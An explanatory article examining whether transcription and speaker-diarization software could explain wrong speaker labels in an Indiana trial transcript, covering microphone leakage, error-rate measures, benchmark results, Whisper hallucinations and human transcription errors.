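An appendix that Wang and colleagues later added to their paper gives the clearest evidence of where this goes wrong. They trained a language model to correct speaker labels in transcripts and checked every change it made in 16 four-person meetings. Changes to runs of one to five words corrected the labels on 585 words and introduced errors on 397. Changes to runs of six words or more corrected 328 and introduced errors on 1,547. They attribute the difference to the number of possible speakers. If a label is wrong in a two-person telephone call, the other person must have spoken, but a four-person meeting leaves three other candidates, and a long speech often contains nothing to distinguish them. The model tended to assign long speeches to whoever spoke most in the surrounding conversation.

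Two remedies worked. One trained the model to leave long speeches mostly alone, and the other rejected any change of more than five words. Both rely on the voice to identify who gave a long speech and on the wording for a short one. This seems right, though neither voice nor wording helps much with a short remark that several people could have made.

### A microphone for each person

When each person's microphone records to its own channel, the software doesn't need embeddings to tell speakers apart. It attributes everything on the prosecutor's channel to the prosecutor. A one-word objection is as easy to attribute as a speech, and when two people talk at once, their words appear on separate channels.

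In practice, every microphone in a room picks up everyone in it. *Cross-Talk Reduction* (2024) notes that the wearer of a microphone is usually the loudest voice on it while speaking. When the wearer is silent, the microphone still picks up other voices more faintly. A recogniser that processes that microphone's channel separately may transcribe them, so a judge's question picked up by the prosecutor's microphone could appear a second time as the prosecutor's. This leakage is easy to find. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) drew on 362 meetings totalling 620 hours for examples of microphones picking up only other people's voices.

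Software can reduce errors from voices leaking into other people's microphones by comparing the channels and crediting speech to the loudest one. *Error Analysis in a Modular Meeting Transcription System* (2025) used the ratio of energy between two channels to decide when someone was speaking, and describes this as more robust to leakage than looking at one channel alone. Its channels came from software that separates voices, but the same reasoning applies to microphones. The method fails when people move closer to someone else's microphone. A lawyer who walks up to the bench may be a metre from the judge's microphone and four metres from their own, so the software would credit the lawyer's words to the judge. The same kind of error occurs when a speaker's own microphone is muted, because their voice is then loudest on whichever other channel picks it up most.

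Courtroom channels also tend to be assigned to locations rather than individual speakers. Indiana's suggested layout puts the judge and jury on the same channel, so even with perfect microphones, the channel alone would not show whether a voice was the judge's or that of a lawyer standing in front of the jury.

Separate channels help only if the software uses them. DiariZen's pipeline starts from a single channel, and Liu and colleagues converted every recording to one channel because pyannote's model takes single-channel audio. If a court reporter mixed four courtroom channels into one file before uploading it, the software would have to work out from the voices who was speaking, which the separate channels had already shown.

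### One exchange, three wrong labels

The fictional exchange below shows how ordinary software could produce each of the three kinds of misattribution that the Indiana court listed. The errors in the Williams transcript may not have arisen this way, since nobody has published how that transcript was made. In the example, the recording is a single mixed channel from late in a trial, so the software already has groups for the judge, both lawyers and the bailiff.

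| Seconds | Who speaks | Words | Label in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.0 | Bailiff | "All rise. Please be seated." | BAILIFF |
| 4.0–9.0 | Judge | "Thank you. Does the State have anything else before we close?" | THE COURT |
| 9.1–11.0 | Prosecutor | "State moves to admit Exhibit 12." | THE COURT |
| 10.8–11.3 | Defence lawyer | "Objection." | BAILIFF |
| 11.8–17.0 | Judge | "Overruled. It's admitted. You may begin your closing argument." | THE COURT |
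| 20.0–1,220.0 | Prosecutor | "Members of the jury, you have heard the evidence…" | THE COURT |

The prosecutor's motion begins a tenth of a second after the judge's question ends. If the software misses the change, it puts 5 seconds of the judge and 1.9 seconds of the prosecutor into a single stretch. The embedding of that stretch is roughly an average over time, so if the two voices have a cosine similarity of 0.30, the stretch has a similarity of about 0.95 to the judge and 0.58 to the prosecutor. The software then groups the whole stretch with the judge's speech, and the transcript attributes the prosecutor's motion to the judge.

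If the software detects the change of speaker but places it half a second late, it attributes only "State moves" to the judge. That would look odd enough for most readers to notice. A language model might correct either error, but a program that rejects changes of more than five words would leave the full six-word motion attributed to the judge.

The objection lasts half a second, and the prosecutor is still talking for the first 0.2 seconds, which leaves only 0.3 seconds of clean speech for the embedding. The defence lawyer and the bailiff are both some way from the nearest microphone, so their voices have a similar echo. Suppose the embedding has a similarity of 0.44 to the defence lawyer's group and 0.51 to the bailiff's. A program with a threshold of 0.60 would start a new group for this one word, while one that assigns unmatched speech to the most similar group would attribute the objection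 to the bailiff.

A live model with four slots could produce the same error in another way. The bailiff speaks first and takes a slot, then says nothing for an hour, and the model reuses the slot for the defence lawyer. If someone has named the slot BAILIFF because it begins with "All rise", the lawyer's objection appears under that name. Anything else the lawyer said in that slot would too, so this would probably leave more than one strange line in the transcript.

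For the closing argument, the prosecutor walks over to the jury and speaks louder. The voice now has a similarity of only 0.52 to the prosecutor's earlier group, so the software creates a new group. It makes no diarization errors after that, and the new group contains all twenty minutes of the argument and nobody else's words. The text begins with "Members of the jury" and discusses evidence and reasonable doubt, as a judge's instructions to a jury also do, so a language model, or a hurried person looking at the first line, names the group THE COURT. At an ordinary speaking speed, that name misattributes about 3,000 words.

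If the software had kept the closing argument in the prosecutor's main group, the wrong name would also have appeared on every question the prosecutor asked during the trial, and someone would surely have noticed. In a courtroom with Indiana's suggested channels, the error could occur without any grouping, because the judge and jury share a channel.

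## Did AI cause the errors in this transcript?

The most likely single explanation for the errors in the Williams transcript is that speech recognition software produced a draft and nobody corrected it properly, but a person typing from the recording could have made all of them. The only reason the court gave for suspecting AI was the types of error. Those are good evidence of AI only if software makes such errors more often than the people who would otherwise have typed the transcript.

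The probability that this transcript began as a software draft also depends on how common such drafts already were. Suppose one Indiana trial transcript in ten starts as a software draft, and this mix of errors is three times as likely in those as in typed ones. The errors then raise the probability from 10% to 25%. If a third of transcripts start that way, the errors raise it to 60%. These numbers are made up, and nobody seems to have published real ones. If the transcript came from the Marion Superior Court, where staff use AI to prepare transcripts, the starting figure should be higher than for Indiana as a whole.

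### Five explanations

Each explanation below predicts somewhat different errors. More than one can be true, for example if software drafted the text and a person then labeled the speakers.

| What happened | Wrong words | Wrong names | Wrong speaker labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody properly corrected a speech recognition draft | Real words that sound like the right ones | Spellings that vary from page to page | Mostly at changes of speaker and on short remarks |
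| A language model tidied a draft | Smooth sentences that may depart from the audio | Consistent spellings, right or wrong | Labels that suit what the speaker says |
| A typist working from audio chose the wrong label | None from this cause | Only those in the label itself | Isolated slips, on speeches of any length |
| A template or default label stayed in place | Stock phrases nobody said | Names from another case | The same label each time, often where a new part of the trial begins |
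| A person misheard the recording | Real words that sound like the right ones | One phonetic spelling throughout | None, unless the person confused two voices |

Felix quotes none of the "typos" he mentions, and although the word normally implies typing, he may have used it for any wrong word. A misspelling like "recieved" would be good evidence that a person had typed the passage, because speech recognition software rarely outputs a string of letters that isn't a word. A real word in the wrong place could come from software or from a person who misheard.

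Lorek's *Brace for Transcript Errors?* describes a Nevada transcript that turned a "countermotion to compel" into "a motion from hell". The court reporter had misheard the phrase, and no AI was involved. The wrong phrase rhymes with the right one and uses ordinary words, so a judge guessing from the type of error could easily have blamed software. Mark DuBois, a legal ethics expert in Connecticut, told Lorek that "our funny transcript cases" began when courts replaced stenographers with monitors who transcribed tapes. That is one lawyer's impression, but Indiana has long made most of its transcripts this way.

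Software explains the wrong names slightly better than a person does. A court reporter normally has the case file, which names the lawyers, so a wrong lawyer's name suggests that the passage was written without it. But an outside typist who received only the audio would have the same problem. Felix writes that names were wrong "in some instances", so they were apparently right elsewhere. That inconsistency fits speech-recognition software, which transcribes a name afresh each time and may spell it several ways, better than a person, who tends to stick to a guessed spelling. But a typist who looked up the name halfway through would also leave a mix of right and wrong names.

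### What the speaker labels suggest

A typist who forgets to enter a new speaker label can produce the same error as diarization software that misses a change of speaker. If the prosecutor made a motion right after the judge spoke, either mistake would make the transcript attribute the motion to the judge.

The objection attributed to the bailiff could also result from a missing label, but only if the bailiff had just spoken. Anyone with the transcript could check this by reading the lines above line 15 on page 177. If the bailiff hadn't just spoken, a person or a program must have picked the label. A template is unlikely to have supplied it, since Indiana's prescribed labels don't include one for a bailiff.

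The error in the closing argument is harder to blame on diarization, because a long speech gives the software plenty of audio to compare. A typist could have caused the error with a single slip. Software could still be responsible if it put the prosecutor's voice from the closing in a separate group and someone misnamed that group. A template is also possible, because the wrong label appears on the first line of a page, where a new part of a transcript often begins. But Felix may have cited line 1 only because the argument ran down the whole page.

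All three misattributions also seem to have been isolated, since Felix says each happened at one "point" in the transcript. If someone had given a main group of voices the wrong name, the error would have run through hundreds of lines. So if the transcript did start as a software draft, either the draft was mostly right or someone corrected most of it.

Of the possible explanations, a language model used to tidy the draft fits these errors least well. A chatbot asked to clean up the speaker labels would probably have corrected any label that had a bailiff objecting. It might still have attributed the closing argument to the wrong person, since the model in the Google study often reassigned long speeches incorrectly. A chatbot asked only to fix punctuation might have left every label unchanged, so it could have been used on the transcript without causing the misattributions.

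Figures for how often human court transcribers choose the wrong speaker label are hard to find, so it is hard to compare them with AI. People clearly have trouble with labels too. The 2023 hearing transcript from Marion County, with its question marks and ambiguous "MS", looks like the work of someone who couldn't tell who was talking.

### Is speech recognition generative AI?

Language Log is much more confident than the court that software caused the errors. The post argues that they "almost certainly" came from a speech-to-text draft that the court reporter failed to correct. That seems too strong, because a typist or a template could have produced the same errors, and the post doesn't discuss either possibility.

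It mainly objects that the court called such software "generative" when people don't use it that way for transcription. It compares the court's wording to using "tilling", "sowing" and "harvesting" interchangeably for anything to do with farming.

A commenter called Kakurady replied that several popular speech recognisers use the transformer, the same neural network design as chatbots, and come from the same companies. Some applications include a large language model, and some chatbots accept audio directly. Kakurady wrote that it therefore "may not be inaccurate" to blame generative AI, though this was speculation without knowing which software was used. Kakurady also suggested that the court reporter might have used an AI assistant to revise the transcript.

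Both sides have a point, and the mathematics shows why. Traditional recognisers combine a model of sound with a model of language and choose the word sequence *W* with the highest value of

P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*).

The first factor is how probable the recorded sound would be if someone had said *W*, and the second is how probable *W* is as English. The language model helps choose between candidates such as "compel" and "from hell", but a sentence that doesn't fit the sound gets a very low score.

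Whisper, a widely used recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has a single network that estimates

P(next word | words so far, sound).

A chatbot does the same thing without the sound. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the part of Whisper that writes the text as a language model conditioned on audio. When the sound is weak or absent, the model chooses each word mostly from the words before it and continues with fluent text. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) compares it to other "large-scale generative models" for this reason. Kakurady is therefore right about how some of this software works, though Language Log is also right about what people use it for.

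The distinction between misheard words and generated text affects what a person checking the transcript should look for. A misheard word usually resembles what the speaker said, so a reader may be able to guess the original. Text that a model generated may read well but bear no relation to the sound, in which case a reader can find the error only by checking the recording. A court reporter who used a speech recogniser could also argue that a rule mentioning only generative AI didn't apply.

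### What invented text looks like

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied hallucinations, meaning text in Whisper's transcripts that nobody had said. They used 13,140 recordings, averaging about ten seconds, from interviews with people who had aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain injury) and with a control group. In spring 2023 they ran the recordings through Whisper twice. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for recordings where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand.

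Whisper had invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method would miss invented text that was the same in both transcripts. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first transcript added text about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. After a sentence about rescuing a father and a cat, Whisper added one about a "blood-soaked stroller". It ended a remark about Cinderella and the prince with "Thank you for watching!", presumably because its training data included online videos. The researchers classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful because they added violence, false facts about people, or false signs of authority such as made-up web addresses.

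These results are out of date, since by December 2023 Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran the same 187 through services from five rival companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was a little biased against Whisper, because they had chosen those recordings after Whisper failed on them. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, tested all six services on 6,185 recordings and again found inventions only from Whisper. All but three of the 56 inventions were in transcripts of people with aphasia. Although the paper is from 2026, its transcripts are from October 2023.

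Newer tests have found the problem in other companies' software. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper model, tested speech recognisers on files containing only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. Zolkepli found that Whisper's large-v3 version still wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of an empty room. That figure rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts as output. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test that found a rate of 40.3% for the same version on different non-speech audio.

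Trials are mostly speech rather than silence, so these percentages would greatly overstate the problem in a courtroom. Zolkepli also searched real recordings for long repetitions and for words where a speech detector found no speech. These turned up in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones but only 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches. A trial has some features of both settings. Reducing invented text can also cause software to miss real speech. One version of Whisper wrote far less during silence but recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the model it was based on. Software tuned this way might well omit a one-word objection.

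Even at a low rate of invention, the transcript of a long recording is likely to contain some invented text. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) quotes a University of Michigan researcher who found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected. A 1% rate is compatible with that finding because an hour contains 360 ten-second stretches. If each has an independent 1% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one in the hour is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 97%.

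At that rate, ten hours of trial would produce about 36 invented passages. The Williams transcript is at least 448 pages long, so it probably covers about ten hours, but the judges mention no invented passages in the quoted footnote. This is weak evidence that the transcript was not an uncorrected draft from an old version of Whisper. The judges would surely have mentioned a witness thanking viewers for watching, but they could easily have missed an extra sentence about drugs.

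A chatbot working from a transcript can make much more serious errors. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over his brief in the murder appeal of Oscar Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence. According to *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026), Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the brief included testimony from four witnesses who did not exist. The brief also attributed statements to real people that they had never made, including accounts of threats by the defendant. Aarons admitted that he hadn't checked the brief before filing it, and told Reuters it was "an honest mistake".

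The Indiana court listed no errors like those in the New Mexico brief. In the three misattributions, the words were apparently spoken at the trial, and only the speakers were wrong. Anyone could also compare the New Mexico brief with the official transcript and find that the witnesses were missing. If a model had put the same testimony into the transcript itself, the appeals court would have had nothing before it that contradicted the testimony.

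### What would settle it

The audio would show who made the motion and the objection, and what the witnesses said at the four places where Felix found typos. It would also show whether the errors occur where software is usually less accurate, such as when two people talk at once. Someone could then run the recording through the programs that the court or its transcribers had available. If one of them produced the same wrong word at line 18 of page 137, and the same odd spelling of a lawyer's name five pages into another day's testimony, coincidence would be unlikely. A failure to reproduce the errors would be weaker evidence, because companies update their software and Whisper's output can vary between runs.

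The audio could also provide evidence of how the transcript was made. Indiana requires court reporters to transcribe false starts, but Mei and colleagues found that most of the services they tested removed broken-off words, and that Whisper sometimes removed repeated ones. If the recording has many false starts and repeated words and the transcript has almost none, software may have removed them, though a human typist might have done the same.

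The software's draft and its edit history would be better evidence. Labels such as "Speaker 3" in the draft would prove that a diarization program had processed the recording, and the history would show whether BAILIFF came from the program or from the person correcting the draft. A transcription company may not have kept these files, but Indiana's recording rule makes it likely that the Williams audio survives. By contrast, Burke and Schellmann report that Nabla, a company whose medical transcription tool uses Whisper, erases the original audio, so its transcripts can't be checked against the audio later.

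The court reporter could say which software was involved, if any, and who assigned the labels. If an outside transcriber did the work, the court reporter may not know. A denial that AI was used wouldn't be conclusive either. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer whose brief cited two fictitious cases denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a public tracker of AI failures still named generative AI as the system responsible in the case, though the same entry accurately recorded her denial.

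## How often does transcription software name the wrong speaker?

Nobody has published a rate of wrong speaker labels for official court transcripts, whether software or people drafted them. The closest measurement is from four Indian Supreme Court hearings, for which transcripts based on DiariZen attributed about 11% of the words to the wrong speaker. In a much larger set of other recordings, the leading programs attributed roughly 2% to 8% of speaking time to the wrong speaker, depending on the program and the number of speakers. These figures are for raw drafts, which a court reporter is supposed to correct.

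### What the error rates count

Word error rate, the oldest measure, ignores speakers. A scorer compares the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the words it got wrong, left out or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken.

Word error rate doesn't count words credited to the wrong speaker. If the software transcribes "State moves to admit Exhibit 12" correctly but credits it to the judge, its word error rate is zero. Changing "admit" to "omit" would be one error in six words, or 17%.

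Diarization error rate measures time instead of words:

diarization error rate = (missed speech + false speech + speaker confusion) ÷ total speech.

False speech is silence or noise that the software marks as speech, and speaker confusion is speech that it attributes to the wrong speaker. Suppose a recording contains 60 minutes of speech, and the software misses 1.2 minutes, adds 0.6 minutes of false speech and attributes 1.8 minutes to the wrong speaker. The errors total 3.6 minutes, an error rate of 6%, but only half of that is misattribution.

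Because the rate counts time, short remarks hardly affect it. If software attributed 30 two-second objections to the wrong speaker, that one minute of errors would add only 1.7 percentage points to the rate for an hour of speech. Some tests also ignore a quarter of a second on either side of each boundary between speakers, since people who mark recordings by hand can't place the boundaries exactly. Those tests wouldn't count a half-second "Objection" at all, because it fits entirely within the ignored time.

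The diarization error rate doesn't measure whether speakers are named correctly either. The software's labels are anonymous, so the scorer has to decide which real person "Speaker 2" stands for, usually by choosing the one-to-one pairing of labels and people that gives the fewest errors. If the software separates two lawyers perfectly and someone then swaps their names, the rate is still zero, even though every question in the trial has the wrong name on it. This method can also count too many errors. If the software puts the prosecutor's closing argument in a separate group from the rest of the prosecutor's speech, only one of the two groups can be paired with the prosecutor. The other counts as confusion, even if a court reporter later names both correctly.

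A third measure, cpWER (concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate), scores words and speakers together. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) explain in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* that it joins each speaker's words, matches the software's speakers to the real ones in the way that gives the fewest errors, and then applies the word error formula. A misattributed word usually counts twice, as a deletion for the person who said it and an insertion for the person credited with it. If the software credits the six-word motion to the judge in an otherwise perfect 1,000-word transcript, the result is 12 errors and a cpWER of 1.2%. Because of this double counting, cpWER can exceed 100%.

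Word diarization error rate is a simpler measure, the share of transcribed words labeled with the wrong speaker. It is probably what a lawyer reading a transcript would most like to know, but few tests report it.

### Meetings and conversations

In *Nemotron 3 Diarization*, Medennikov, Park and colleagues (2026) published the best results to date on several standard collections, using NVIDIA's new eight-speaker model. They tested it on the same meetings twice, once with mixed audio from close microphones and once with audio from a distant one. They scored overlapping speech and allowed no margin for timing errors where a speaker starts or stops.

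| Meetings | People in each | Error rate, close microphones | Error rate, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (16, English) | 3–4 | 9.25% | 11.14% |
| AliMeeting (20, Mandarin) | 2–4 | 6.40% | 10.47% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 (160, English) | 3–7 | 6.77% | 11.00% |

The model also had an error rate of 9.10% on 250 telephone conversations among two to six people, this time with the quarter-second margin. On DIHARD III, a deliberately difficult collection of 259 recordings with one to nine speakers, its error rate was 12.73%, compared with 14.5% for DiariZen.

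A court should expect worse results, because NVIDIA trained the model on other parts of all these collections, so the test recordings resembled its training data. The meetings also have few speakers compared with a trial. *Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization* (2026) notes that all but one of the AMI recordings have exactly four speakers and that most of those in DIHARD have fewer than four. VoxConverse, a collection of online videos, has up to 28 speakers, but they rarely talk over each other. According to *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, overlap makes up 3.5% of its speech on average, compared with 16% in AMI.

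Much of the diarization error rate comes from mistakes other than naming the wrong speaker. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* found that missed speech was the largest component for every system it tested except Sortformer. Menon and colleagues report that on 1,418 recordings totalling 213.5 hours, DiariZen had an error rate of 14.5%, of which speaker confusion made up 4.0 percentage points. Its confusion rate was 2.7% in recordings with up to four speakers and 5.6% in those with more. For the NVIDIA model, the rates were 1.6% and 8.1%, though its training data included 136 of the recordings.

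Medennikov and colleagues also fed the diarization into a speech recogniser and scored the result with a version of cpWER that requires each word to appear within five seconds of when someone said it. On the distant NOTSOFAR-1 recordings, the error rate was 18.95%, compared with 15.45% when the recogniser had the correct speaker timings. Imperfect diarization therefore accounted for about 3.5 points and the recogniser for the rest.

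Courts are more likely to buy a commercial service than to assemble research programs. Vispute and colleagues tested five such services on 129 meetings from the NOTSOFAR-1 dataset, using audio from one distant microphone per meeting. The meetings had three to seven people, and about 30% of the speech overlapped.

| Service | cpWER |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 33.6% |
| AssemblyAI | 37.2% |
| pyannoteAI | 39.5% |
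| OpenAI | 47.2% |
| Deepgram | 55.1% |

ElevenLabs and Deepgram had almost the same word error rate (30.4% and 31.7%), so Deepgram's much higher cpWER must have come largely from crediting words to the wrong people. Most of ElevenLabs's errors were wrong or missing words. This comparison is rough because the two measures treat overlapping speech differently. Vispute and colleagues work for Foyer, which has a competing system, but they report that ElevenLabs beat it on this measure, which makes the figures easier to trust.

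The study mainly tested whether software could keep track of the same people from one recording to the next. Twelve people took part in the 129 meetings. After each service had processed a meeting, a shared voice-matching program tried to match its speakers to those in earlier meetings. The program identified 14 to 16 different people from ElevenLabs's output, 71 from OpenAI's and 75 from pyannoteAI's. A court that uploads each day of a trial as a separate file would face the same problem. The judge might be Speaker 1 on Monday and Speaker 4 on Tuesday, so someone would have to assign the names again each day and could get them wrong.

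### Court hearings

The Indian hearings seem to be the only courtroom recordings with a published error rate for current speaker-labeling software that is measured in words as well as time. Three lasted about five hours and one lasted 18 minutes. They had up to 23 speakers, who used Indian English and some Hindi. Menon and colleagues marked the speaker boundaries by hand and ran every system's output through the same speech recogniser.

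| Source of the speaker labels | Diarization error rate | cpWER | Words under the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sortformer with four slots | 51.9% | 82.7% | 40.1% |
| Sortformer plus a program that links voices | 24.9% | 24.4% | 5.1% |
| DiariZen | 35.7% | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Hand-marked speaker boundaries | – | 15.9% | 0.9% |

The researchers built the linking program themselves and work for Adalat AI, which develops transcription tools for Indian courts. They chose its settings beforehand using other recordings, so they didn't tune it to these hearings. But four hearings is a tiny sample, and the ranking varied between them. In the hearing with five speakers, adding the linking program raised Sortformer's diarization error rate from 25.3% to 30.0%.

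The hearings also came with speaker timings that software had produced by aligning the transcript with the audio. Menon and colleagues scored those timings against their own hand-marked timings and found an error rate of 41.1%. Using the software's timings as the answer key would have revealed very little about how well any of the systems performed. The hand-marked timings are also limited, because only one person marked each hearing and nobody measured how often two people would have agreed.

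At 150 words a minute, a ten-hour trial has about 90,000 words. With an error rate of 5.1%, software would attribute about 4,600 of them to the wrong speaker, and with a rate of 11.1%, about 10,000. The Indiana judges found only three misattributions, so a draft with that many errors would have needed extensive correction before they read it.

In 2021, Tumminia and colleagues reported a diarization error rate of 13.8% on United States Supreme Court arguments. That figure covers only speakers whose voices were in their library of reference clips.

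Other tests on legal speech have mostly measured how accurately software transcribes words. *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2022) adapted a recogniser to British legal vocabulary to reduce its word errors. *The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) used word error rate to compare commercial software with court reporters' transcripts of more than 30 hours of Quebec inquiry testimony and judgments. In Britain, the justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament that a test in the immigration tribunal had "evidenced strong accuracy" (*Criminal Proceedings*, 2026), which may refer only to the words. There appears to be no comparable public test of speaker labels in depositions, the sworn interviews that American lawyers conduct before trial.

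### Conditions that make errors more likely

Transcription software handles overlapping speech poorly. Four of the five commercial services in Vispute and colleagues' test output only one speaker for each word or segment, so their transcripts don't show when two people are talking at once. When the researchers tested their own system on 20 of the meetings, its cpWER was 34.4% if it separated the voices first, 42.5% if it transcribed the mixed sound, and 55.4% if it left out the overlapping parts. *LaCour!* (2023), a collection of European Court of Human Rights hearings, needed manual correction because Whisper's text was inaccurate wherever two speakers overlapped. Lawyers often object while someone else is still talking, so trials tend to have overlapping speech at moments when it matters who said what.

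Short remarks give the software little sound to compare. In *Speech recognition technology for assessing team debriefing communication and interaction patterns*, researchers used pyannote to label speakers in recordings of medical staff discussing a training exercise, and checked the labels by hand in five of them. They report that the labels were right 97.78% of the time on average, although their five individual figures average 96.8%. Even in these favourable conditions, they describe remarks of up to ten seconds as difficult for such software, and nearly every objection is shorter than that.

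Finer timing helps with short turns. The new NVIDIA model labels speakers every 10 milliseconds, compared with every 80 for its predecessor. When Medennikov and colleagues trained a version without the finer output, the overall error rate on their test recordings rose from 10.4% to 12.7%.

Similar voices are a problem for any program that relies on embeddings. When Menon and colleagues replaced the network that produced their embeddings with a smaller one, speaker confusion in recordings with more than four people rose from 11.1% to 16.7%. *Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis* reports that pyannote confused examiners with patients when their voices were alike or the recording was quiet. Its researchers preferred a language model that identified the speakers from what they said, but the paper lists a lower score for the language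 model (0.82) than for pyannote (0.92), so either the scores or the conclusion must be wrong.

The table of meetings shows the effect of distance fairly clearly because only the microphones changed between recordings of the same conversations. Moving to a distant microphone added between 1.9 and 4.2 percentage points to the error rate. Distance can also affect one side of a conversation more than the other. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that in police body-camera recordings, the officer wearing the camera was usually easier to hear than the civilians. The software that separated overlapping voices worked adequately with two people but performed poorly with three or more.

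### Accent and dialect

Differences in accuracy by accent are better documented for words than for speaker labels. The National Court Reporters Association's *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites a Stanford University study in which speech recognisers got about 20% of words wrong for white men and 40% for Black men. Its figures for women, 35% for white women and 19% for Black women, look like a mistake, because the same passage quotes the researchers as saying that the software misunderstood Black speakers twice as often as white ones. The 35% is almost certainly the average for all Black speakers, and the 19% the average for all white speakers. The recognisers in that study are also several generations old.

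In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley report a newer British test with a lower error rate. They ran a recogniser based on Whisper on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who spoke Punjabi English. The overall word error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. In 32.4% of the substitutions, the wrong word changed the meaning but made sense in context. Multiplying the three figures gives about two such words in every hundred. These errors are worrying because a person reading without the audio would probably accept them.

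Harrington and colleagues used recordings from linguistic research rather than police interviews and edited each one to contain a single voice, so their test could not produce a misattribution. Diarization compares voices and ignores the words, so a strong accent doesn't necessarily cause errors. An accent could still lead to wrong labels if the recogniser mistimes a word or if a language model assigns speakers based on garbled text. How often that happens to speakers of different dialects is unknown.

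Accuracy also varies between individual speakers. *Written evidence (POL0002)*, the linguist Lauren Harrington's submission to a House of Lords committee, describes a mumbling speaker for whom Whisper got 30% of the words wrong. Harrington has also found that recognisers sometimes omit overlapping speech and the remarks next to it, even when a person can easily hear the words.

### How accurate are people?

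There is no human error rate to compare with the 5% or 11% from the Indian hearings. The 0.9% in the table isn't one, because the hand-marked speaker boundaries given to the recogniser were also used to score it. It shows only that a recogniser puts few words under the wrong speaker when a person has already marked who is talking.

Harrington's evidence includes a test in which her group at the University of York asked participants to find and fix the errors in a software transcript. The software had written "Yeah I know" where the speaker had said "But yeah, no", which turned a denial into something close to an admission. Only 40% of the participants corrected it. Harrington attributes this to priming, because people tend to hear the words they have just read. The participants were not court reporters, and the error was in the wording, not the speaker label. Still, a person who reads BAILIFF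 before hearing a muffled "Objection" might be primed in much the same way.

People also make serious errors without software. Police once mistook a recorded conversation about how much the speakers could lift in the gym for one about drug weights. Richard Rhodes, a forensic speech expert who contributed to Harrington's evidence, produced an independent transcript of the recording.

The National Court Reporters Association argues in a white paper that automated transcription "has no place" in a justice system dedicated to equality, partly because it makes more errors than trained court reporters. The Stanford study supports the point about equality, but it compared groups of speakers and didn't test court reporters, so it doesn't show that they make fewer errors. The association, whose members have jobs at stake, may well be right about a skilled stenographer who can see the room, but its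 argument would be more persuasive if it tested stenographers and software on the same trial.

Companies that sell transcription have the opposite interest. Sonix's *Best Transcription Tools For Interrogations in 2026* gives "99% accuracy or higher" as the industry's target for interrogation transcripts that a court could admit, not as a measured result. In a 90,000-word trial, an error rate of 1% would still leave 900 wrong words. If the 99% refers to words, a transcript could also score 100% while attributing a 3,000-word closing argument to the judge. Prevail promises that any misattribution in its certified transcripts "must get past more than one trained set of eyes and ears". This review should catch many errors, but it isn't evidence of how many remain.

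### Other transcripts with errors

The Indiana footnote seems to be the only well-documented instance of a court confirming that a filed official transcript named the wrong speaker. Judges may correct speaker labels more often than this suggests, in footnotes that nobody collects. The better-known transcript cases involve other kinds of error.

In *U.S. v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan, the government supplied an AI-generated transcript of a police interview that quoted the defendant as saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, reports that Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard him ask, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" The difference mattered because police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer. The transcript identified the speaker correctly but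 got a word wrong. It was unofficial, and Berg noted that no court reporter had checked it.

A human stenographer produced a much worse record in New York. According to New York Appellate Digest (2026), the main stenographer at the trial of Joseph Meyers missed substantial parts of the proceedings and often typed "blah blah blah" instead of what people said. Nobody discovered this until the appeal. The state's highest court upheld the conviction after the missing parts were reconstructed at a special hearing.

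A Texas appeal document, catalogued under Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2015), quotes a court reporter's record with errors closer to the Indiana ones. One lawyer says "I see dog dog I agree with everything", and the judge calls Wednesday an "addable day", presumably meaning "a doable day". One passage is attributed to "SPEAKER TWO". The odd words around that label look more like stenographic strokes that nobody had finished converting into English, and a stenographer can enter a numbered speaker as a placeholder, though an appeals judge who saw the label in 2026 might well suspect diarization software. Unlike BAILIFF, the label also makes clear that the speaker is unidentified.

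The three known misattributions in the Williams transcript amount to about one every 150 pages. This rate can't be generalized to other transcripts, because the judges commented on this one only for being unusually bad. Estimating the general rate would require checking the speaker labels in randomly chosen transcripts against the recordings.

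## What can a wrong speaker label do to an appeal?

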